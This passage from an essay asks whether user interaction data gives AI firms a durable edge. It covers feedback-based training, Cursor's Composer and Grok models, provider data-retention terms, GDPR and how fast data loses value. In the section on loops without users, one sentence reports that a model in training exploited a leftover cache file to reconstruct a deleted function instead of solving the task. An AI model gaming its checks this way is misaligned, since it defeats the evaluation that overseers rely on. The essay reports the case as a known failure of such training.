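A = log(probability after seeing the user's next message / probability before)

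If a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and objects, the extra words become less likely once the objection is in the model's context. A word whose probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 scores −1.4, and training makes the model use it less often. If the user changes the subject instead, the scores stay near zero and the model learns almost nothing.

The researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard maths and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on chat, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got worse at maths and coding. The other two models, from a different family, gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on chat.

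The choice of conversations made a large difference. The 14,000 came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of the original logs. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's chat score rose only to 50.7%, and its maths and coding score fell slightly. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers halved its chat score to 18.9%, partly because older and weaker models had written some of those answers.

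The conversations are also public, and the answers in them came from OpenAI's models, so any entrant could run the same training. The experiment does not show whether a company with a hundred million private conversations would gain much more.

Cursor uses almost the same method without involving users. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake in training, such as calling a missing tool, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point ("Reminder: Available tools…") and trained the model towards the answer it gave with the hint. Hints can therefore replace user complaints when software can detect the error.

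The best evidence that users notice things software misses comes from Don-Yehiya et al. They took 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an answer, and had a strong model and a weak model each revise the answer with and without the objection. The strong model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the objection and 70% when it didn't. The weak model fixed 53% and 26%. For the cases in which only the revision made with the objection fixed the problem, they asked a leading AI model which revision was better. It chose correctly in 34% of the strong model's cases and 54% of the weak model's. A rival that lacked customers and used an AI judge instead would miss much of this information.

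Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model can correct an answer after someone objects to it, but not whether training on the objection helps the next user. Their automatic measure of whether a problem had been fixed agreed well with human reviewers on artificial conversations but only weakly on real ones. Users' objections may also become less valuable as models improve, since the strong model fixed 70% of the problems without help.

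Researchers can also overstate what users' judgments add. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Critics argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that training on the site's data could improve a model's performance there by 112%. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment had used a fixed benchmark of 500 items, not the live site. The 112% figure therefore does not measure how much live votes improve a model for ordinary users.

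### What made the leading models better

Cursor is a good place to look for the value of interaction data because it trains on live use and has every reason to advertise the results. Its announcements credit the following changes for the improvement in each model:

| Model | What Cursor credits |
|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same base model |
| Composer 1.5 after release | Live training on users' reactions |
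| Composer 2.5 | Harder tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and hints at the point of a mistake |
| Grok 4.5 | Trillions of tokens of Cursor data, a broader mix of other data, and hard tasks with checkable results |
| Grok 4.6 | A longer training run, model-written data, and many kinds of simulated task |
| Grok 4.7 | A larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours |

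Cursor made the Grok models with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX. Usage data appears in two of the table's six rows, and computing power appears in some form in most of the others. According to Cursor, adapting the base model to make Composer 1.5 took more computation than training that base model. Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that a competitor could also use.

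Grok 4.5 is the strongest evidence in the table that the data is valuable. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the data captures, in more detail than public code does, how developers work and how AI agents use their tools. But the announcement doesn't compare the model with one trained without this data. Cursor also credits difficult problems for which engineers specified how to check a solution. Groups of AI agents then built and tested the training environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months.

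Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* does not mention user feedback, and neither does the short description of Grok 4.7. Cursor may still be using it, because announcements emphasise what is new and can leave out routine methods. But if live feedback were the main source of progress, Cursor would probably have mentioned it.

People who write or check examples also contribute. OpenAI first trains its models on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning, in which user ratings are one signal among many.

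### Do loops need users?

Kartik Hosanagar, a professor at the Wharton School, argues that a lasting advantage comes from designing the product so that users' ordinary actions continuously produce reward signals and the model improves in near real time. In a talk summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, he began with Jasper, whose writing tool had helped it reach a $1.5 billion valuation by late 2022. The tool relied on a model that any competitor could use, and ChatGPT undercut it almost overnight. Hosanagar also doubts the value of a private archive, since general models overtook the specialised BloombergGPT within a year. He advises investors to look at how a product's feedback loop works rather than at its current performance, which rivals can easily match.

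Cursor's Tab fits this description well. Programmers accept its suggestions with the Tab key or ignore them as part of their normal work, and each response trains the next version. Hosanagar's case is strongest for qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as whether an explanation was clear or an edit was what the programmer had in mind. Jackson and colleagues make the same point when they note that the computer running the code is much easier to simulate than the person supervising the work.

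But Hosanagar thinks the most powerful feedback loop doesn't involve people. A model can write code, check whether it compiles and passes its tests, and improve without waiting for anyone. He credits this for the rapid progress of AI coding tools. If he is right, these tools, the best example of a self-improving product, are weak evidence that customer data gives a company a lasting advantage, because a rival with enough computing power can run the same checks.

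Composer 2.5's training shows how such a loop can work without users. An AI agent deletes a feature from a working program that has many tests. The model being trained has to rebuild the feature, and passing the tests counts as success. The method needs real code, which is publicly available in large amounts, but no record of anyone using Cursor. Like user feedback, it can go wrong. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like.

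Customers' requests may still be valuable in this kind of training. Engineers can learn from them which problems are common and which the current model fails to solve, and can turn them into checkable tasks where customers permit it. This advantage would be smaller than Hosanagar's loop suggests, because a competitor could learn much of the same by interviewing or hiring programmers.

### Do the most popular products have the best models?

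ChatGPT's much larger audience did not give OpenAI a widening lead, which suggests that usage data is not decisive. ChatGPT had far more users than Anthropic's Claude in April 2025. In August 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) published scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 62 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61. Grok 4.6 also scored 61, up from 56 for Grok 4.5. A one-point difference means little, so OpenAI was level with two smaller rivals sixteen months after the user comparison.

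The comparison is rough because the companies' users do different things. A million programmers may provide more useful data for training a coding model than a hundred million people asking for recipes. Cursor's data match the task more closely, and its own benchmark, CursorBench, tests the kind of work its customers do. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* reports CursorBench scores of 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 46.3% for Grok 4.7 and 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cursor's records of its own customers therefore did not give it the best model for their work, although Anthropic also had data from its own coding agent, Claude Code.

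Cursor did better on value for money. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* put Composer 2.5 third on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. Its faster version cost $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Usage data may have helped Cursor specialise, though it built Composer 2.5 on a cheap open base model and attributes the improvement mostly to synthetic tasks. Benchmarks may also miss some of what a model learns from users. Cursor says it worked on how Composer 2.5 communicates and how much effort it spends on a task, which existing tests don't capture well.

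GitHub's early lead and years of extra interaction data did not keep a competitor out of the market either. Copilot went on sale in 2022 and was already using programmers' past acceptances to decide which suggestions to show. Cursor arrived the following year with no users, and *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceX paid $60 billion for the company in August 2026. Copilot remains a large product.

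SpaceX's purchase of Cursor supports both sides of the argument. SpaceX bought customers, engineers and software along with the data, so nobody can tell how much it paid for each. It had already trained a model on trillions of tokens from Cursor, which suggests that it valued the data. Cursor (2026) emphasises that the deal gives it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, which it needs to build stronger models and run them more cheaply. Few companies had a better refinement cycle, yet Cursor still concluded that it needed far more computing power. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX's product took the name Grok Build at the end of November.

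Even if more popular products clearly had better models, that would not prove that user data had improved them, since people also move to a product because its model is already better. To separate these effects, a company would have to train the same model with and without its users' records and publish both results. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran that comparison on small models and public logs, and most of the gains were a few points or less.

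## Who is allowed to keep and use the data?

Kleine Buening and colleagues could train on their 14,000 conversations because the logs were public. An AI company that wants to train on its own customers' conversations needs some form of permission. OpenAI and Anthropic seek permission from consumers, but they promise not to train on business customers' data unless those customers opt in.

### Consumers' chats

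Anthropic used to differ from its competitors by not training on users' chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. That changed in August 2025, when the company asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). It keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Users still had this choice after the July 2026 revision, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

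Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists exceptions to the user's choice about training. Even if the user has agreed, the company does not train on incognito chats, or on files in a connected service such as Google Drive unless the user copies their contents into the chat. But it may train safety models on conversations that its safety filters flag, whatever the user chose. When someone rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

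OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), it also uses the content people provide when they give feedback. Neither company's policy gives the percentage of users who opt out, so outsiders cannot tell how much consumer traffic ends up in training.

Five years is far longer than some training methods need. Cursor's Tab learns from responses that are only hours old, so a 30-day limit would hardly affect it. A long archive is more useful for fine-tuning, because engineers can reuse the same corrections for several generations of models.

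### Business customers' data

For businesses, the default is the reverse. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", which means everything the customer and its users send to Claude and everything Claude returns. OpenAI's services agreement similarly bars the company from using such content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI repeated the promise in August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*.

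Both promises cover the API, the interface through which other companies build products on a model. If a start-up runs its writing tool on Claude, Anthropic cannot train on what the tool's users type, but the start-up can keep the logs and learn from them if its users agree. These contracts therefore leave most of the interaction data with the company that has the customers rather than the one that supplies the model. The start-up also owns Claude's answers, but it may not use the service to train a competing AI model.

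Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, but the changes do not apply retroactively. A customer that objects has a month to leave before the new terms apply to its data.

### What a provider can still learn

A provider that cannot train on content can still see how much each customer uses the product. In its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) gave itself this "usage data", which includes the volume of use but not the content. The data shows which customers' use is growing, but not what they use the product for.

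Providers can learn more from aggregate statistics. *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise. The researchers sorted the messages by task and job title and matched them against the companies' financial results. Chavez, who runs a company that sells privacy software, accepts that OpenAI's models do not learn from this data, but argues that the company does, since its contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated data to improve its services. A provider can use such statistics to decide which features to build or which tasks to simulate in training, but not to judge whether a particular answer was good, which the refinement cycle requires.

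Chavez also describes work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent most of a year on it, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough and put about 10,000 AI agents on the same problem. It announced a solution on 8 September 2026, the day after Buckmaster posted his results. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its tools had helped improve its models. Two days later it said an internal review had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. By OpenAI's own account, a rumour about where the pair were making progress was enough for it to redirect a great deal of computing power. This shows that knowing what customers are working on can be valuable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI learned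 this from their data.

Contracts still need to clarify how they treat the text that reasoning models produce before they answer. In *Alex Karp was right*, Fish (2026), who heads a data company whose software runs without the cloud, points out that OpenAI's promise covers "Input" and "Output" and that nothing in the agreement places this hidden reasoning in either category. The gap may be smaller than he suggests. Anthropic, for example, treats what customers submit as confidential and may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, so reasoning that repeats a customer's secrets would probably have some protection.

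Providers can also ask for volunteers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to train on data that businesses in its Development Partner Program submit, and OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes an opt-in setting for API customers. Volunteers may not be typical customers, but a large provider can get enough data even if few customers volunteer. By the earlier estimate, one cycle of Cursor's Composer training takes about 30,000 long tasks. If 1% of usage comes from volunteers, a provider whose customers run three million tasks a day can collect enough data for a cycle every day. At the same rate, a start-up with 30,000 tasks a week would need almost two years. Rules that require consent can therefore favour firms that are already large.

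### Limits in European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six lawful bases for each use of personal data. These include the person's consent, the need to perform a contract with them, and the company's "legitimate interests", unless the person's rights outweigh those interests. A separate rule, purpose limitation, requires the company to state why it collects the data and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. For example, a company that collected chats only to answer questions could not simply decide to train on them.

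OpenAI relies on its contract with users as the legal basis for answering their prompts and on legitimate interests for training on them. Using legitimate interests gives it more training data than asking for consent would, because users are included unless they object, rather than only if they opt in.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority told OpenAI to use consent or legitimate interests, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, gave people a way to object, and restored the service after about four weeks. That month it also added a setting that kept users' chats out of training, but only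 if they switched off their chat history, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly*. OpenAI could therefore keep learning from users, but under new terms.

Europeans can also have their data deleted, but it is easier to delete chat logs than to remove what a model has learned from them. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for data that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, users who withdraw permission for training keep their stored chats out of future training runs, but their data remains in models that the company has already trained. If many customers left and deleted their chats, a company would lose part of its archive but keep most of what it had learned from them.

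### The 2026 dispute over company know-how

On 1 July 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, told CNBC that businesses were paying AI labs for tokens that created no value while the labs took their intellectual property. He accused the labs of stealing their customers' "alpha", an investors' term for whatever gives a firm its edge. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026).

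Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a more careful argument that month. The economist Kenneth Arrow had observed that someone selling information must reveal it before a buyer can judge what it is worth. Nadella argued that AI reverses the problem, because the buyer "risks giving away knowledge, just in order to use what they bought" (PPC Land, *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*). He singled out the corrections people make when a model is wrong, writing that "every correction is distilled into institutional know-how" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). If so, a provider could use one customer's corrections to improve its product for that customer's competitors, which is a form of across-user learning.

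The no-training clauses contradict the simplest form of this charge. Nadella's description does fit customers who opt in and employees who do company work on personal accounts, where the consumer terms apply. Kahn (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat*, found no evidence that the labs were taking customers' property in the way Karp suggested, and thought a company like Boeing had little to fear because Anthropic is not going to build jets.

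Kahn did think software companies had some reason to worry. Anthropic had worked on a design tool with Figma, which makes design software, and Anthropic's product chief sat on Figma's board. Figma pulled out after it discovered the tool would compete with its own product more directly than it had realized, and the Anthropic executive left the board. Semafor raises a similar worry about the engineers AI labs send to help customers install their models, since they come back knowing how banks and retailers work. In both cases people would carry the know-how, so a ban on training would not stop it.

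Weeks before Karp's interview, Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, told investors that it was "a fair question" why customers should trust the company. Part of his answer was that Anthropic did not want to replace whole markets and that its coding agent had not put Cursor out of business.

The critics sell alternatives. Karp was promoting a new product from Palantir and Nvidia that lets customers run AI under their own control. Microsoft sells cloud services that let companies keep their data and switch between models. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025, according to ProMarket, but it also has its own models. Sunil (2026) reports in *Microsoft trains sales staff to steer customers away from OpenAI, Anthropic* that Microsoft trained its sales teams to promote its own models and Copilot products over those of the two labs. OpenAI and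 Anthropic have just as much reason to deny the charge.

Customers have objected strongly to data retention even when the data was not used for training. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days to check for misuse, including chats from businesses it had promised zero retention. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), a consultant described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. OpenAI responded in August by previewing a system that looks for misuse across many requests without letting its staff read them. Anthropic then softened its rule, allowing eligible businesses to use the models without retention until it could offer a version that keeps the data on the customer's side.

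Some companies are turning to open models that they can run themselves, so the provider receives no interaction data. Nolan reports that open models account for 29% of the traffic through one intermediary, Vercel, although cost is also a reason to use them. Companies that run their own models have to maintain them and may give up some capability.

### Taking an assistant's memory elsewhere

A product that learns about each user can keep its customers even if nobody trains on their chats. ChatGPT and Claude store notes about a user and use them in later conversations, so a new assistant starts at a disadvantage. In the earlier worked example, the switching cost reached 56.1 once the product had nothing left to learn about the customer. If the customer could bring enough history for the new product to start at 20 out of 30, the switching cost would be only 10.

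A good deal of that history is already text, which makes it easy to move:

| What the old assistant has | Can the user take it along? |
|---|---|
| Past chats | Yes. ChatGPT can export them all |
| Stored memories and written preferences | Mostly, by copying them as text |
| Access to email, calendars and files | No. The user has to connect each service again |
| Chats in an employer's account | Only if the employer allows it |
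| What a model learned from the user's chats in training | No |

The simplest way to move memories from one AI assistant to another is to ask the old one to list everything it has stored, then paste the list into the new one. Anthropic has built an import feature for Claude around this method. How well the transfer works depends on how complete the list is and how the new assistant uses it. For example, a note that someone "prefers short answers" does not record which long answers they liked.

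The GDPR also gives people a right to data portability, but it covers the data they provided, not what a company inferred about them. It may therefore exclude a preference that an assistant deduced from someone's behaviour. People exercise the right individually, so a rival that receives one user's chats can serve that user better but learns little about everyone else. The rival would learn about many more users if a law ordered the firm to share its pooled data.

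Businesses can avoid much of the problem by storing their instructions, documents and records of corrections outside the assistant. Nadella recommends this, together with software that lets a company switch between AI providers. ProMarket points out that a company that builds such a system on Microsoft's cloud comes to depend more on the surrounding Microsoft services, whichever model it uses. Changing clouds would then be harder.

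## How fast does accumulated data lose its value?

Anthropic keeps consenting users' chats for five years, but a five-year-old chat may be much less useful for training a model than one from last week. Interaction data loses value over time for three reasons.

- **The world changes.** People search for new products and events and use new slang, so old queries cover less of what people ask today.
- **Users change.** Someone who bought textbooks last year may now be furnishing a flat.
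- **The product changes.** A log of the suggestions that programmers rejected last year describes the mistakes of last year's model. The current model may have stopped making them, and the log has nothing on its new ones.

### A stock that leaks

Dierickx and Cool compared a firm's accumulated assets to a bathtub with a hole in it, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a company collects 100 units of data in each refinement cycle, and everything it already holds loses 20% of its value per cycle. It has 100 units after one cycle, 180 after two and 244 after three. The loss grows with the stock until, at 500 units, the company loses 100 per cycle and collects 100. The stock then stops growing, however long the company continues. In general,

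ceiling = units collected per cycle / share lost per cycle

An entrant that starts with nothing and collects at the same rate has 500 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) units after n cycles, which is 336 after five and 446 after ten. By then the incumbent's lead has fallen from 500 units to 54. If the incumbent lost its users and stopped collecting, its stock would also fall to 54 units in ten cycles.

The result depends heavily on how fast the data ages:

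| Share lost per cycle | Ceiling | Entrant after ten cycles | Entrant's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 915 | 18% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 803 | 40% |
| 20% | 500 | 446 | 89% |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | almost 100% |

As data ages, a company loses the advantage of having started early but keeps the advantage of having more users. An entrant that collects only 10 units per cycle can never hold more than 50, a tenth of the incumbent's stock. If old clicks lose their value, Bing could not match Google's 13 months of clicks even in the 17.5 years that the court cited, because its first records would be nearly worthless long before it collected the last.

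On the Bing learning curve, if logs never lose value, an entrant as popular as an incumbent with a ten-year head start is still 0.4 percentage points behind after ten years. If logs lose 20% of their value a year, the gap is only 0.06 points. An entrant with an eighth of the incumbent's users stays about 1.2 points behind in either case.

### Measured half-lives

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, measured how fast Reddit posts lose their value as data. They trained a small language model on 100 megabytes of posts from one date and tested how well it predicted the next word in later posts. Then they calculated how much fresh text would have produced an equally good model. For example, if 50 megabytes would have been enough, the old text had kept half its value.

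| Reddit topic | Half-life in years | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| History | over 100 | 0.4% |
| Relationships | 67 | 1% |
| Technology | 13 | 5% |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 | 8% |
| Politics | 4.6 | 14% |
| World news | 3.0 | 21% |
| Hockey | 2.8 | 22% |

If one cycle takes a year, data in the worked example loses value about as fast as world news posts do. The long half-lives are extrapolations, since Reddit dates only from 2005. Data also doesn't lose value at a constant rate. Political posts from 2012 lost most of their value in 2015, as the next presidential campaign took shape, and hockey posts gained and lost value with the seasons.

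Valavi and his co-authors conclude that when data ages fast, a continuous flow of it is worth more than a fixed stock. They add that this makes a large user base more important, which could concentrate the market.

### Clicks, songs and purchases

Recommendation systems learn from what people click, play or buy, and this data is closer to a typical product's interaction data than Reddit posts are. The most extreme case is the market for corporate bonds, where old data can make recommendations worse. In *Rolling Forward* (2025), a simple ranking of the most popular bonds scored 0.78 out of 1 when it used the previous five days of trading interest and 0.32 when it used the full history. A more sophisticated model that gave recent data more weight could include older data with little harm.

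Listening habits drift more slowly. A Spotify study, *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), trained a model on music and podcast listening from 2015 through 2021 and then updated it every six months. Without updates, the model fell increasingly behind one that kept training on all the new data. Updates with 20% of the new data, selected to match recent listening while keeping some variety, closed 72% of the gap after one year and 78% after three. A random 20% closed 38% and 42%. An entrant with a fifth of Spotify's users would be closer to the random case, because the researchers needed all the data to select the best 20%.

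Old records can also seem worthless when the model has merely forgotten what it learned from them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Memento*, report that advertising models at Meta that train on a 30-day window can lose more than half of their predictive performance on patterns from six months earlier. The loss is largest for seasonal shoppers and people who buy something only every few years. Meta built a system that looks up relevant records from more than a year of each user's history, and the share of ads that people clicked on Facebook rose by 1%. That gain is worth a lot of money at Meta's size, but a rival could probably compete without it.

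A user's history may lose value more slowly than a popularity ranking. In *ChronicleRec* (2026), researchers hid each user's latest 1,000 actions from a model that predicts behaviour on a video app. The model's score fell from 0.558 to 0.550, where 0.5 is random guessing, so it kept about 86% of its advantage over guessing. However, people can get through 1,000 short videos in a week or two, so the remaining history may still have been fairly recent.

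### Text and expert labels

Language models also do best on text from around the time of their training data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate models on web text from each year and found that performance fell as the gap between training and test years grew. It fell more when the test text was newer than the training text, which is the case for every released product.

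They also tested labelled examples, which are closer to what a company collects from its experts or customers. When they trained a model to identify the root causes of software vulnerabilities, examples from the most recent year gave accuracy 2.63 percentage points higher, on average, than examples from all earlier years. The experiment held the number of examples constant, so an incumbent with ten times as many might still do better than an entrant. For scientific preprints, models gained no clear advantage from training only on recent text. Thomas and his co-authors recommend using old data less often instead of discarding it.

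Some of the apparent ageing of data comes from how researchers write their tests. In *Test of Time* (2025), the scores of eight leading models fell on fill-in-the-blank questions about scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. When a language model wrote questions about the same papers, the decline disappeared.

A new entrant can keep a model's general knowledge up to date as easily as an incumbent, because this doesn't require private logs. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*) trained six small open models further on newer public web text, using a single machine with eight AI chips. Five of the six answered more questions about recent news correctly, and their other abilities barely changed. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a broader set of 40 billion.

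### Search engines that kept less

European regulators accidentally created a test of how much old search logs are worth. In April 2008, an EU advisory group urged search engines to keep logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 that December, and Microsoft cut Bing's from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Yahoo then raised its period to 18 months in April 2011.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, reasoned that people who get poor results search again, on the same site or another one. They used British web traffic records to measure how often people leaving a search engine went straight to a search site. To remove seasonal patterns, they compared the change at the engine that had shortened its logs with the change at its competitors over the same weeks. If shorter logs had made results worse, repeat searches should have risen more at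 that engine than at its competitors.

The study found no statistically significant effect from any of the three changes in how long search engines kept data, over two, four or six months. After both cuts in retention, the estimates even pointed to slightly fewer repeat searches. Chiou and Tucker conclude that historical data gives a search engine less of an advantage than people sometimes suppose.

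But the companies mostly anonymised their old logs instead of deleting them. Microsoft promised to remove the internet address attached to each query, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's post *Yahoo! Data Retention* describes Yahoo's 90-day limit as a limit on identifiable data. Both engines could presumably still count which pages people had clicked for each query. The policies mainly cut the link between a person and their past searches, so the study is better evidence about within-user learning than about the pooled archive. Even for within-user learning, Yahoo said it returned to 18 months because it needed more data on user behaviour to personalise its services.

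The estimates are also imprecise. The average search site in the data received 0.85% of an engine's outgoing visits, and the six-month results are compatible with a rise of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in that share after either cut. Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure may miss subtle differences in quality, that they could not observe long-term effects, and that neither company was the market leader. Google had funded other research by Tucker, but not this study.

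### Can a firm forget how to use its data?

A company can lose know-how even when its files are intact. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that aircraft manufacturers lose some of what they learned from building earlier planes, which economists call organisational forgetting.

Other economists have questioned this explanation. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* describes a study of production costs for two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011, around labour strikes. Supervisors and managers kept working while the usual workers were away. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then quickly returned to normal, which suggests that managers had preserved the know-how. But strikes are short, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a long fall in production.

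An AI company would suffer an equivalent loss if the engineers who know which records to exclude and which rewards backfire left. A rival that hired them could benefit both from their knowledge and from the company's loss of it. In the model by Besanko and colleagues, moderate forgetting can help a leader stay ahead, but this applies to data only if companies lose a substantial amount of such knowledge or their data ages substantially.

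### Corrections of a weaker model

Amazon has a large stock of corrections that human editors made to the output of its older translation systems. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, tried to use them to improve a much stronger model. Because editors fix a draft instead of translating from scratch, most of the corrected translations were worse overall than what the new model could already write.

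Standard training on the corrections did little to improve the model. The researchers measured the share of English-to-Hindi passages that passed all seven of their quality checks. Training the model to imitate the corrections raised that share by 1.8 percentage points. Training it to prefer each correction to the original draft, a common method called direct preference optimisation, made no measurable difference.

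The corrections still reflected Amazon's preference for conversational over formal Hindi, which the new model lacked. The researchers therefore devised a method that makes the model less likely to produce either the old draft or its correction, especially the draft, while keeping it close to its own answers. The model can then learn from the difference between the two versions without copying either. The pass rate rose by 14.9 points, and by 13.8 points when professional translators did the checking. Almost all the gain came from style and fluency, while accuracy fell slightly. In Turkish, where the researchers had not selected corrections for style, the gain was 4.6 points.

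The model already had Amazon's written style guide in its instructions, so it learned something from the corrections that it had not learned from the guide. A competitor with the same base model would get its general quality but not what the corrections added.

Meta deals with stale user reactions by collecting new data for every version of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions. For each one, the team rebuilt part of the training set from the latest conversations, using preference models to select good answers to users' messages. Seven of the eight versions Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, one by 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth.

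Meta's approach separates logged user requests from users' reactions to the answers. A request remains useful after the model changes because the new model can answer it, while a reaction applies to the old answer and becomes outdated with it. Meta also found reactions noisy, and used trained annotators' judgments as its main reward signal.

### The BloombergGPT case

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg seemed to have shown that a private archive could produce a better model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) described a 50-billion-parameter model trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text from 2007 to 2022 and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model clearly outperformed comparable models on financial tasks and matched them on general ones.

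Its lead over general models lasted only months. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested the versions of OpenAI's models available that July:

| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports, in conversation | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
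| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT in three of the four comparisons without special training on a financial archive. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models did better because they were larger. The researchers had to take BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, so the test conditions were not identical.

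Much of Bloomberg's archive was not exclusive. Web pages made up 42% of all the training text, and many of the company filings were public. Documents that Bloomberg wrote made up 0.7%. The archive did not record how customers used Bloomberg's products, so the case is weak evidence against flywheels. It is better evidence against expecting a lasting lead from training one model on an archive. Nobody published a test of GPT-4 with Bloomberg's archive added, so the data may still have been valuable after the model no longer was.

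### When a better base model helps the owner of the data

The value of a dataset is the difference between the best product a firm can build with it and the best it can build without it. A better base model also improves the product built without the data, so it often shrinks that difference. In Li and colleagues' test on headlines, a small model trained on labelled examples scored 95, which was 20 points better than ChatGPT but only 9 points better than GPT-4. On news sentiment, a small trained model beat ChatGPT by 5 points but trailed GPT-4 by 2. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so these margins have probably shrunk further.

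Data that teaches a general skill, such as writing fluent Hindi or reading a balance sheet, is the most likely to lose its value, because developers of general models can teach the same skill from other sources. Data about one company's preferences, customers or results is more likely to keep its value, because developers cannot learn, for example, which of two correct translations Amazon prefers just by building a stronger model.

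A better model can even raise the value of data by using records that earlier models ignored. Meta had the old purchase histories before it built its retrieval system, but its models got little from them. The owner benefits only if rivals have no similar records to use with the same new technology.

### Data that ages slowly

Records lose value slowly when they describe something that doesn't change, like the effects of the gene variants in Myriad's database. Records of medical outcomes that depend on treatment lose value faster, since survival rates from before a new drug are of little use for predicting how patients who take it will do. Medical writing also changes. When Thomas and colleagues gave models additional training on biomedical abstracts, the most recent year's abstracts always prepared them best for the following year's.

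Data on rare failures can keep its value for a similar reason. A child running into the road from behind a parked van looks much the same as it did ten years ago, although a driver-assistance system's new cameras may record it differently. Software failures change faster, as the vulnerability experiment showed.

When data loses value slowly, an incumbent's early start counts for a lot. At a loss of 2% per cycle, an incumbent has about 3,200 units after 50 cycles, while an equally popular entrant has 915 after its first ten. But slow-ageing data also stays useful to any rival that gets a copy. Myriad's competitors needed each variant's classification only once, whereas a rival that obtains a fast-ageing search log soon needs a new one, which is why freshness matters in the EU's order on sharing search data.

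## Can rivals reach the same quality without the same data?

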